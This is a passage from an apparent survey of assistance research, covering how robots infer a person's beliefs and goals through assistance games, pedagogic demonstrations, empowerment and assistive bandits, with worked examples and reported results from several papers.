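All these inferences can fail if the person is wrong about what her commands do. Suppose she watches the arm through a camera that faces her, and doesn't realise that left and right are reversed. She wants the cup, so she pushes right twice, and the robot assigns a 94% probability to her wanting the jar. If the robot instead treats it as equally likely that she understands the controls or has them reversed, the two pushes provide no evidence about her goal, because she could want the jar and understand the controls, or want the cup and have them reversed.

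The robot can resolve this by first watching her do a task whose goal it knows. Suppose someone asks her to fetch the jar and she pushes left twice. The robot is then 94% sure that she has the directions reversed. When she later chooses an object for herself and pushes right twice, it can be 89% sure that she wants the cup.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this idea to more complicated controls. Its algorithm looks for beliefs about how the world works that, if true, would make a person's actions on known tasks close to optimal. One known task is usually not enough, because any action would look optimal if the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different goals.

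The researchers tested the method on a simulated user in a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled beliefs about what the direction buttons did. Standard IRL, which assumed the user understood the buttons, failed to infer the correct rewards. When the researchers first estimated the user's beliefs from known tasks and gave those beliefs to the same IRL method, it inferred the rewards accurately. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

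Twelve people also played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Their actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did, as though they underestimated gravity. To help a player, the program worked out where she expected her command to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players' rate of successful landings rose significantly, and they crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

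This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but not that they were correct. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players regardless of what they believed. The researchers couldn't compare the estimates with the players' true beliefs, and they tested reward inference only in simulation.

The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, but people learn from practice. If the woman with the camera realises that the picture is reversed, she will start pushing left for the cup. A robot that still corrects for her old mistake will then take her to the jar.

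## Assistance games and demonstrations meant to teach

The woman with the reversed camera was only trying to get her cup. If she knows that the robot is still inferring what she wants, she may also move in ways that show it her goal, and the robot may start helping while its estimate is uncertain. An assistance game is a mathematical model of both behaviors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). An earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal MDP, treated the person as part of the environment, so it left out her incentive to teach.

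### The game

The players are a human, the demonstrator, and a robot, the learner. As in an MDP, there are states, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ, but both players act and the next state depends on both actions. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that describes what the human values. Before play starts, the first state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. The model therefore leaves out people who are still finding out what they want. At each step, both players observe the state, act and see what the other did.

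The robot's aim, fixed from the start, is to maximize the human's reward. If she wants coffee, it makes coffee for her rather than learning to seek coffee for itself. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, so she gains from informing the robot only because it can then do more for her.

A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. In general, finding one is extremely hard when two cooperating players have private information, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. She takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator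 learns from what she does. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. Its hidden states are the combinations of s and θ, so there are 20 for a house with 2 rooms and 10 candidate values of θ.

The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. But with three actions per player and 10 candidate values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ × 3, or about 177,000, possible instructions to choose from at every step. The solution also assumes that both players agreed on their policies in advance, which is unrealistic for a person and a household robot.

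### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat apprenticeship learning as an assistance game with a learning phase and then a deployment phase in which only the robot acts. The robot gets no new evidence during deployment, so its best policy is to maximise the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

In the paper's example, each phase consists of a single action. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

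An expert demonstrator makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment, which is two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ½ and makes 90 staples. The robot makes 50 of each only if she makes one of each, which an expert would do only if θ were exactly ½.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1 and the robot's 50 of each are worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 from the robot's. It is the better choice whenever 51 is at least 92θ and at least 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Expert demonstration is therefore not the best response to a robot that expects one.

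Her choice now provides 1.39 bits about θ, compared with 1 bit from an expert's. The average total reward rises only from 69 to 69.27, because just 11% of possible demonstrators have a reason to change what they make. Their average gain is 2.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then started from a random cell and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point and weaker further away, with random weights between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, as though the human were an ordinary noisy expert.

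The researchers compared an expert human with an instructive one, who chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here θ is the list of true weights and φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, so the first term is her own reward. φ_θ is the feature total that the robot would expect from someone with her weights, and η sets how much she cares about matching it. In one of the paper's examples, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. The instructive human visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the truth.

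Across 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates, with both 3 and 10 features (p < 0.0001 on every measure). The robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately rational. At a rationality parameter of 0, it ignores the demonstration. At very high values, many reward functions lead to the same predicted path, so the human cannot signal which one is hers. The experiment shows how much teaching could help under ideal conditions, because the simulated human knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, while real people would have to guess.

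### Reading a demonstration as a lesson

If people choose demonstrations to teach, a robot might infer more by assuming they do. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when that assumption is wrong. A literal human simply acts on her reward function, and a literal robot assumes she does. A pedagogic human chooses demonstrations that are informative to a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes she chooses them this way.

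In one example, a robot watches its owner to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If she doesn't mind, a literal owner walks on the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic owner always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If she minds, both kinds of owner walk on the pavement. Suppose the robot initially gives a 50% probability that she doesn't mind, then sees her on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers that probability to one third. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it lowers it to zero.

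Now suppose a shortcut across the grass is worth 3 to her if she doesn't mind the robot using it and −1 if she does. The literal robot takes the shortcut even after seeing her on the pavement, because 3 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ is positive. The pedagogic robot takes it only after seeing her on the grass. The average rewards are:

| | Literal owner | Pedagogic owner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

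Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human, in any game with a shared reward. They first show that a literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help. They then show that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson therefore never leads to a higher reward than mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour.

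In a test of this idea, 60 people gave demonstrations in a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned the points that another person would later score after studying their demonstration. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

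As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with literal participants than the literal robot was with participants who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were teaching, though not significantly so. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the participants who had a reason to teach. In a simulated population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, so people must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways.

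A model that predicts people better doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose owners of one type gave demonstrations A, A and B, and owners of another type gave B, B, C, C, C and C. A model in which both types give B a third of the time fits these data perfectly, but it makes B useless for telling the types apart. A model in which the second type gives B two thirds of the time makes the data four times less probable but identifies the owners slightly better. This is because the robot also wrongly assumes that the two types are equally common. The second type is actually twice as common, so the two errors partly cancel out.

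### A teacher who adapts to the learner

Teaching a literal robot works better if the teacher can see what it has already learned. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a teacher who looks at the robot's current policy, chooses a starting state, and demonstrates her own optimal policy from there. The robot treats this as an ordinary demonstration and slightly adjusts the weights of its reward function, and then the process repeats.

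A teacher who knows the robot's update rule and the target weights can always pick the demonstration that moves the robot's weights closest to the target. When sufficiently good demonstrations are available, each one she picks removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number needed to bring the robot within ε of her own performance grows only with log(1/ε). If each demonstration removed a fifth of the distance, ten would reduce it to about a tenth. Amin and colleagues found the same growth rate when the learner designs its own tasks instead of the teacher choosing demonstrations.

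A more realistic teacher doesn't know the update rule. This teacher tests the robot after every five demonstrations, then demonstrates the situation in which the robot's expected reward differs most from its own. In a driving simulator with eight types of road, the robot's weights reached the target much faster with either teacher than with randomly chosen demonstrations. Both teachers were programs, so the study doesn't show how well people would choose demonstrations.

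The method failed when the robot had no way to represent what the teacher valued. In one test, she liked driving in the carpool lane except when police were present. The robot's reward function, a weighted sum of features, couldn't express this exception. The testing teacher kept returning to the carpool lane without making progress, and the robot did worse overall than it did with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave the robot a more flexible reward function. They also warn that a robot that learns so quickly from well-chosen demonstrations is probably easy to mislead with malicious ones.

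### Helping while still learning

In reward learning, a robot usually estimates the reward function and then acts on its estimate. Shah, Freire and colleagues compared this with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's side of an assistance game is a partially observable Markov decision process, and its solution is a single policy for asking questions, watching and acting. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued that combining these activities in one policy leads to more useful behaviour.

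One benefit is that the robot chooses questions for their relevance. Suppose it has to make its owner one drink this morning and doesn't know whether she prefers tea or coffee, or which of eight arrangements she likes for the cellar shelves. If all the possibilities are equally likely, asking about the shelves would provide 3 bits of information and asking about the drink only 1. A robot designed to learn the most accurate reward function would ask about the shelves, while one designed to help her this morning would ask about the drink. If there is no coffee in the house, it doesn't need to ask.

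The robot can also act before it is certain. Both drinks need hot water, so it can put the kettle on before she comes down and leave the choice of drink until it knows more. A robot that must finish learning before acting would make her wait for the water. Shared-autonomy robots save time in a similar way when they move towards two objects before they know which one the person wants.

The robot keeps learning while it acts, so the human's ordinary actions remain useful evidence. If she takes out the teapot, the robot no longer needs to ask what she wants to drink.

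If the robot has a correct model of how the demonstrator behaves, the best assistance policy can't do worse than the best two-stage policy, by the same argument as for schedules. An assistant depends on that model throughout, because it treats everything she does as evidence.

### An assistant that helps build houses

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. They place and break blocks of various types in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

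The assistant started with much less uncertainty about the goal than the about 1,330 bits it would have had if all goals were equally likely. Most arrangements of blocks don't look like houses, and the assistant had trained on many plans for real houses.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, the PPO assistant contributed only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. An assistant can't look ahead in the same way, because the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore also predicts the human's next action and the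 type of block that belongs in each cell. To reduce noise in the reward estimates, the method uses the fact that only the human's actions are evidence about the plan.

Training also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of how they played. Models that assumed near-optimal behaviour predicted real people poorly. One, an approximation of a Boltzmann demonstrator, finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these models were the least helpful to the other simulated humans. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of the recordings and finished 44% in five minutes. Many results on inferring rewards assume a Boltzmann demonstrator, so they may not hold for real people.

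With the chosen model, the simulated human needed 179 block actions instead of 245, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper built only 3%, and the simulated human still needed 241 actions.

After one practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human helper. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the others itself.

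These results show that an assistant can infer enough about a complicated goal to be useful. They don't show how much sharing control added to the inference, because the study didn't include an assistant that watched first and built later for comparison. Some of the help, such as digging a foundation, also requires little knowledge of the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user whose task the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, unlike when training rewards each reply separately.

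### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no guarantee of finding a good pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game with T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The robot sees her action and responds. Both then observe a reward between 0 and 1, so the robot gets feedback that an ordinary IRL learner lacks.

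The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for the human and one for the robot. The algorithms are guaranteed to earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that pair's total reward, minus a shortfall of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

An example shows why 63% is the limit. Suppose the owner can press one of several buttons, and the robot responds to each with a particular breakfast tray that suits some of her moods. The best pair of policies assigns trays to buttons so that the trays together suit as many moods as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm guaranteeing more than 63% would imply RP = NP, meaning that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are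 quick to check. Reaching 63% is feasible because the trays have diminishing returns. A new tray adds less when the others already suit many of the same moods.

The players also have to coordinate without a central planner. In the proposed scheme, the human computes a plan for both of them and changes it rarely. For each of her actions, the robot tracks which responses have worked well recently, so it can adapt when her plan changes. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new plan, the bound on the shortfall drops from the order of T^(3/4) to the order of √T. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten actions each, however, the constants make the T^(3/4) bound at least 100 times larger, so it guarantees nothing until the players have played hundreds of millions of rounds.

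The guarantee is of limited use for a household robot, because the owner would have to follow the algorithm too. The guarantee also assumes that her preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the previous rounds, then in some games any algorithm's regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With two possible signals and at least three possible preferences, the regret can be at least a sixth of a point per round.

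### Helping without inferring a reward

All these methods assume that a robot has to find out what someone wants before it can help her much. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) argues that the robot can instead increase her empowerment, which is how much her actions influence what happens next. The paper measures this as the mutual information between her current action and future states. Suppose a robot can unlock two rooms and its owner is equally likely to want either. If both are open, her action determines which room she ends up in, so her empowerment is one bit. If only one is open, she ends up in the same place whatever she does, so her empowerment is zero. The robot therefore unlocks both without asking which she prefers.

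Helping a person by increasing her empowerment avoids some of the problems of reward inference, such as having to model her mistakes. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proposed empowerment for situations with many possible goals, where inferring the right one is difficult. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward. But the guarantee applies to an average over people whose rewards are spread evenly across all possible states, not to any particular person.

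They tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate real players. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in every kitchen, but the reward-inference method it was compared with was weak. That method was only slightly better than random actions in the first kitchen, no better in the second and much worse in the third. AssistanceZero shows that a robot can infer a far more complicated goal and use it to help real people.

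Programming provides better evidence for empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. For training data, the researchers took code written by people and selected the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015), and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The training data reflect what programmers usually want to write next, although the assistant doesn't infer an explicit reward function. It hands control back when the next step is uncertain, much like the robots that ask for help when they can't predict the demonstrator's action.

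Empowerment can't settle a choice between options that give a person equal control. If the robot could unlock only one of the two rooms, either choice would leave her with zero bits, and the robot would have to know which room she preferred. Maximising empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer options for holidays after deciding to have a child, a decision that a robot maximising the family's options might discourage. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant that empowered its user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96% of simulated environments, depending on the conditions.

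Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, in which a person's control over the future is a proxy for her unknown reward function. The two approaches can also work together. If the robot opens both rooms, it can infer which one the owner prefers from her choice, assuming she chooses optimally.

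## People who are still finding out what they want

When a robot unlocks two rooms for its owner, her choice shows which one she prefers only if she already knows. If she has never spent time in either, her first choice is a guess, and she has to try a room to find out whether she likes it. Researchers model this problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at random with its own unknown average. The player has to divide her turns between trying different machines and playing the one that has paid best so far.

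In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) added a robot to this problem. In each round, the person asks for an option. The robot sees her request and carries out either that option or another. She then sees what it did and experiences the reward, which the robot never observes. Unlike in an assistance game, neither player knows the reward function at the start, and only she gets direct evidence about it.

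The robot could always do what she asks, so the best robot can't leave her worse off than she would be alone. How much better off it can make her depends on how she learns and what her requests reveal.

### Mistakes and ignorance

Helping someone who knows what she wants but makes random mistakes is easy. The robot can serve whatever she has asked for most often. Let μ* be the average reward of the best option and p* the share of her requests that name it, and let μᵢ and pᵢ be the same quantities for a worse option. Chan and colleagues prove that each worse option costs her at most

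(μ* − μᵢ) / (√p* − √pᵢ)²

in expected reward over all time. If she asks for tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, and the wrong drink costs her 1, the bound is 5. The robot will therefore serve her at most five wrong drinks on average, however many years it works for her. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, every strategy has an expected regret that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds, for some set of rewards.

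The same rule can fail when she is still learning. Suppose she knows that a cup of tea is worth 0.6 to her, and she has just bought a coffee that she would enjoy on 80% of mornings. A good cup of coffee is worth 1 and a bad one 0. She always asks for the drink with the higher average so far, starting with the coffee. If the first cup is bad, which happens one time in five, she switches to tea. The robot soon serves only tea, because that is what she asks for most. She never tastes the coffee again and loses an average of 0.2 per morning. After a hundred requests for tea, a robot that modeled her as a noisy expert would be almost certain that she preferred tea.

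The robot can fix this by serving every option from time to time, whatever she asks for, without ever stopping, though the rate falls towards zero. For example, it could make coffee on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 10 of the first 100 mornings and 100 of the first 10,000. The average for coffee then approaches 0.8, and she starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round goes to zero for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The proof doesn't show how long this takes. A robot that counts all her requests equally won't switch until her requests for coffee outnumber all her earlier requests for tea.

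### A poor chooser who is easy to help

Some people follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. They ask for the same option again if it was good last time, and otherwise switch to another at random. On its own, this rule performs poorly. Suppose tea is good on 80% of mornings and coffee on 40%. Someone who follows the rule leaves tea after 20% of cups and coffee after 60%, so she drinks tea on three quarters of mornings and never improves.

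With a robot's help, the same person can do as well as anyone. Suppose the robot made tea yesterday. She asks for tea again today if yesterday's cup was good, and for coffee if it was bad. The robot therefore knows every reward she has received and can use the best bandit strategy on her behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest possible regret when each reward is either good or bad. This works because she loses nothing by asking. The robot can treat a request for coffee as a complaint about yesterday's tea and still make tea today.

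Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for how much her requests must reveal. Suppose each of N options is equally likely to be the best, so the robot starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty. After seeing her requests, it picks a wrong option with probability at most f. Now imagine telling someone who knows the robot's pick which option is really best. Saying whether the pick is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability at most f, naming the best of the other options takes at most log₂(N − 1) more. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + f log₂(N − 1) bits, and her requests must have removed the rest:

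information ≥ log₂ N − 1 − f log₂(N − 1) ≥ (1 − f) log₂ N − 1.

With 16 options and an error rate of 5%, her requests must provide at least 2.8 of the 4 bits. With two options, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because it allows a full bit for whether the pick is right. At a 5% error rate, whether the pick is right carries only 0.29 bits, and using that figure raises the minimum to 0.71 bits.

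A person's requests can't reveal more about the best option than she has learned from experience. If she has hardly tried some of the options, her requests can't give the robot enough information to identify the best one, however she makes them. A robot that acts only on its current best guess can therefore fail even with someone who communicates perfectly.

### Tests with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with four options over 50 rounds. Each option had its own fixed probability of being good, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The robot was a neural network trained with one kind of simulated person. With its help, the person who followed win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5. The best unassisted person, who used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. The Gittins index is a sophisticated strategy that is optimal for a closely related problem.

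The next table shows how much reward the robot added over the 50 rounds. In the last column, the robot wrongly assumed that the person knew her preferences and made only random mistakes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Correct model | Assumes she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
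| Bonus for uncertain options, plus noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The small loss for the Gittins index in the middle column comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided it by copying her requests. The last column is worse in every row, and in four of the five rows she would have been better off without the robot. A wrong model of how she learns can also do harm. The robot trained for win-stay, lose-shift reduced the reward of three of the other four people, but the robot trained for the first person in the table helped everyone except the one who used the Gittins index.

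Across twelve variants of these strategies, the researchers also measured how much a person's first five choices revealed about the best option. People whose choices revealed more tended to have less regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). Among several variants that differed only in how random they were, the less random ones did better with help.

A robot can also model a person's caution. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a robot that treats its user's risk aversion as a bias and corrects for it. The user's average return rose from 82.0 to 84.1 when the risky option was better (not quite significant, p = 0.058) and fell from 161.4 to 159.2 when the safe option was better. The robot had to assume that the user's caution was an error and not something she valued.

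### Explore for her, watch her, then act

People often object when they ask for one thing and get another. Chan and colleagues therefore studied a second arrangement, in which the robot decides at the start of each round whether to act itself or let the person act. If she acts, her choice takes effect and the robot observes it. The robot observes nothing about her preferences in rounds when it acts itself.

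This resembles delegation, but a robot that handed over control whenever it was uncertain would do so on the first morning, when she knows no more than it does. The trained robots instead began by trying all the options about equally often, so that she could find out how good each one was. They then let her choose for several rounds and, in the remaining rounds, served the option that her choices suggested was best. The first stage appeared only when the robot had trained with a person who was still learning. A robot has no reason to explore for someone who already knows her preferences.

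A small example shows why this order works. Suppose the owner has bought two new teas, and she will enjoy one on 80% of mornings and the other on 40%. Neither she nor the robot knows which is which. The robot serves each tea the same number of times and then lets her choose once. She picks the tea she has enjoyed more often so far, or tosses a coin if they are tied, and the robot serves her choice from then on. Each morning with the worse tea gives her, on average, 0.4 fewer enjoyable cups than the better tea would.

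| Servings of each tea first | Chance she picks the better one | Information from her choice | Expected loss over 50 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 10.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.12 bits | 6.2 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.37 bits | 4.0 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.55 bits | 3.5 |

If each tea is served five times, she loses 2.0 on the five mornings with the worse tea. The 9% chance that she then picks the wrong one adds an expected loss of 1.5. Serving each tea ten times would lose her 4.0 before she chose one. The best amount of exploration also depends on how long the arrangement will last. Over ten mornings, the best plan of this kind is to serve each tea twice.

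The robot's servings change what she knows about the teas, though they aren't evidence of what she likes. Walking to room B and handing over control also changes the situation in which she chooses, but that change is in the house rather than in her memory. To interpret her choice, the robot has to average over all the ways the cups could have turned out. After one serving of each tea, there is a 48% chance that only the better one was good and a 44% chance that the two came out equal. If she picks at random when they are equal, she picks the better tea with probability 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

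In this example, one handover is enough because she always picks her current favourite. A person who sometimes chooses at random has to choose several times before the robot can identify their favourite, which is presumably why the trained robots watched for more than one round.

A robot that only watches has to wait for her to try both teas, and she may settle on one before giving the other a fair chance. Sharing control can produce better evidence here because the robot improves the knowledge behind her choices. The drawback is that she has to drink tea she might not have picked. Chan and colleagues observed the three stages in their trained networks' behavior, but did not prove that this order is always best. Their simulated people also never forgot a reward or resented the robot's experiments.

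### Taking turns

Chan and colleagues also tested strict turn-taking, which gives the robot less freedom. The robot has to act in early rounds, when it knows little, and has to let her choose in late rounds, when it may already know the best option and she may still make mistakes. If she picks the worse tea on one in ten of her turns, she loses another 0.8 good cups over 20 late turns. But turn-taking guarantees that the robot sees her choose every other morning.

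In both arrangements, the robot reduced the regret of three of the five simulated people, including the one who followed win-stay, lose-shift. But that rule lost some of its advantage because her choices now always took effect, so she had to drink coffee to show that she disliked the tea. A robot that assumed the person already knew her preferences did worse than no help in almost every case.

### What changes of mind reveal

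A person who is still learning what she likes can reveal more than one who already knows. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. One usually delivers an apple and the other a banana, but each delivers the wrong fruit with probability ε. The robot observes the fruit but not which kind the person likes.

Suppose she values the fruit she likes at 1 and the other at −1, and chooses as a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1. If she already knows what she likes and how the buttons work, her first choice provides 0.47 bits of information when ε is 0. When ε is 0.4, which button she presses hardly matters, so two choices together provide less than 0.06 bits, and when ε is 0.5 they provide none.

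Suppose she has to learn by tasting, and values each button at whatever it last gave her, or 0 if she hasn't tried it. Her first choice is random. If an apple comes out, she presses the same button again 73% of the time if she likes apples and 27% of the time if she doesn't. Her second choice provides 0.16 bits of information whatever ε is. The information comes from her reaction to what she tasted, even if that reaction is a mistake because the buttons make no difference.

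Reactions like this can also resolve ambiguities. Once the woman knows that she hates the cellar stairs but likes the cellar, she behaves exactly like someone with neither feeling. But on her first trip, she discovers that she hates the stairs before she discovers that she likes the cellar, so she may avoid the cellar for a while. Giles and Chan tested an environment with four reward functions that the robot could not distinguish by observing a fully informed demonstrator. With a simulated person who was still learning and had β = 5, the robot became almost certain of the right one.

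In a 5 × 5 grid, the learning demonstrator was more informative than the informed one at β = 2, but less informative at β = 10. In small random environments, the learning demonstrator's individual runs were less informative on average, but together they revealed more. Giles and Chan suggest that an informed demonstrator keeps answering the same question, while a learning one answers many questions less clearly.

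The robot gets this benefit only if it knows that she is learning. In the grid, it started with a 4% probability for each of 25 reward functions. When it wrongly assumed that she already knew everything, its probability for the true one was still barely above 4% after 181 runs. Guessing wrong about how she learned often did much less damage. These results support the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them, at least when the robot will assume that they are experts.

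A robot that only watches can estimate how much worse one option is than another. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who tries all her options in rotation and drops one as soon as its average reward is clearly too low. As she gathers more evidence, a smaller gap is enough for her to drop an option, so the robot can infer the size of the gap from when she drops it. If she plans 10,000 rounds and uses a standard threshold, dropping an option after 200 tries implies a gap of about 0.61, and after 800 tries, about 0.30.

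Guo and colleagues prove that, with two options, the robot's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of her regret, so halving the error requires four times the regret. The method also requires her to adapt to what she finds. If she tried every option for a fixed period and then committed to the best one, the robot would learn which one she had picked but not how much better it was.

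In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer a demonstrator's current beliefs about her options, though those beliefs may be wrong. In one version of their model, she picks each option with probability Φ((μ − κ)/σ), where μ is her estimate of its reward, σ is her uncertainty and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If she has two options, each with a σ of 0.2, and picks the first 70% of the time, she must estimate its reward to be 0.21 higher. The difference would be 0.93 if she picked it 99% of the time and 1.24 at 99.9%. A robot would need hundreds of choices to tell those last two cases apart, so it learns most while she is still undecided. Their simulations with estimated choice probabilities are unrealistic for a person, because the demonstrator makes at least 500 choices before updating her beliefs.

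### Studies with people

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 rounds each, alone and with four programs that suggested which machine to play. One program explored early and became steadily greedier. Its regret when playing alone was only 1 point lower than a standard program's, but people did 6 points better with its suggestions.

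People switched to the suggested machine on the spot only about once per game, but the suggestions affected their later choices. With the best program, people took less than 2 rounds on average to play a machine it had suggested, compared with 5.4 rounds for the same kind of machine when they played alone. A program can therefore guide someone's exploration without taking control. But these programs had access to the rewards, so the study doesn't show that a program can infer rewards from real people's choices.

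In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on recordings of 12 people learning to control a robot arm. A robot used this model to teach ten other people by blending its commands with theirs. The arm drifted to one side, and the robot first exaggerated the drift so that they would notice it. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal than when they learned unaided (p = 0.001). They were learning how the arm moved, not what they wanted. The researchers tested influence on preferences only in simulation, where the robot already knew which goal was best and steered the simulated person towards it.

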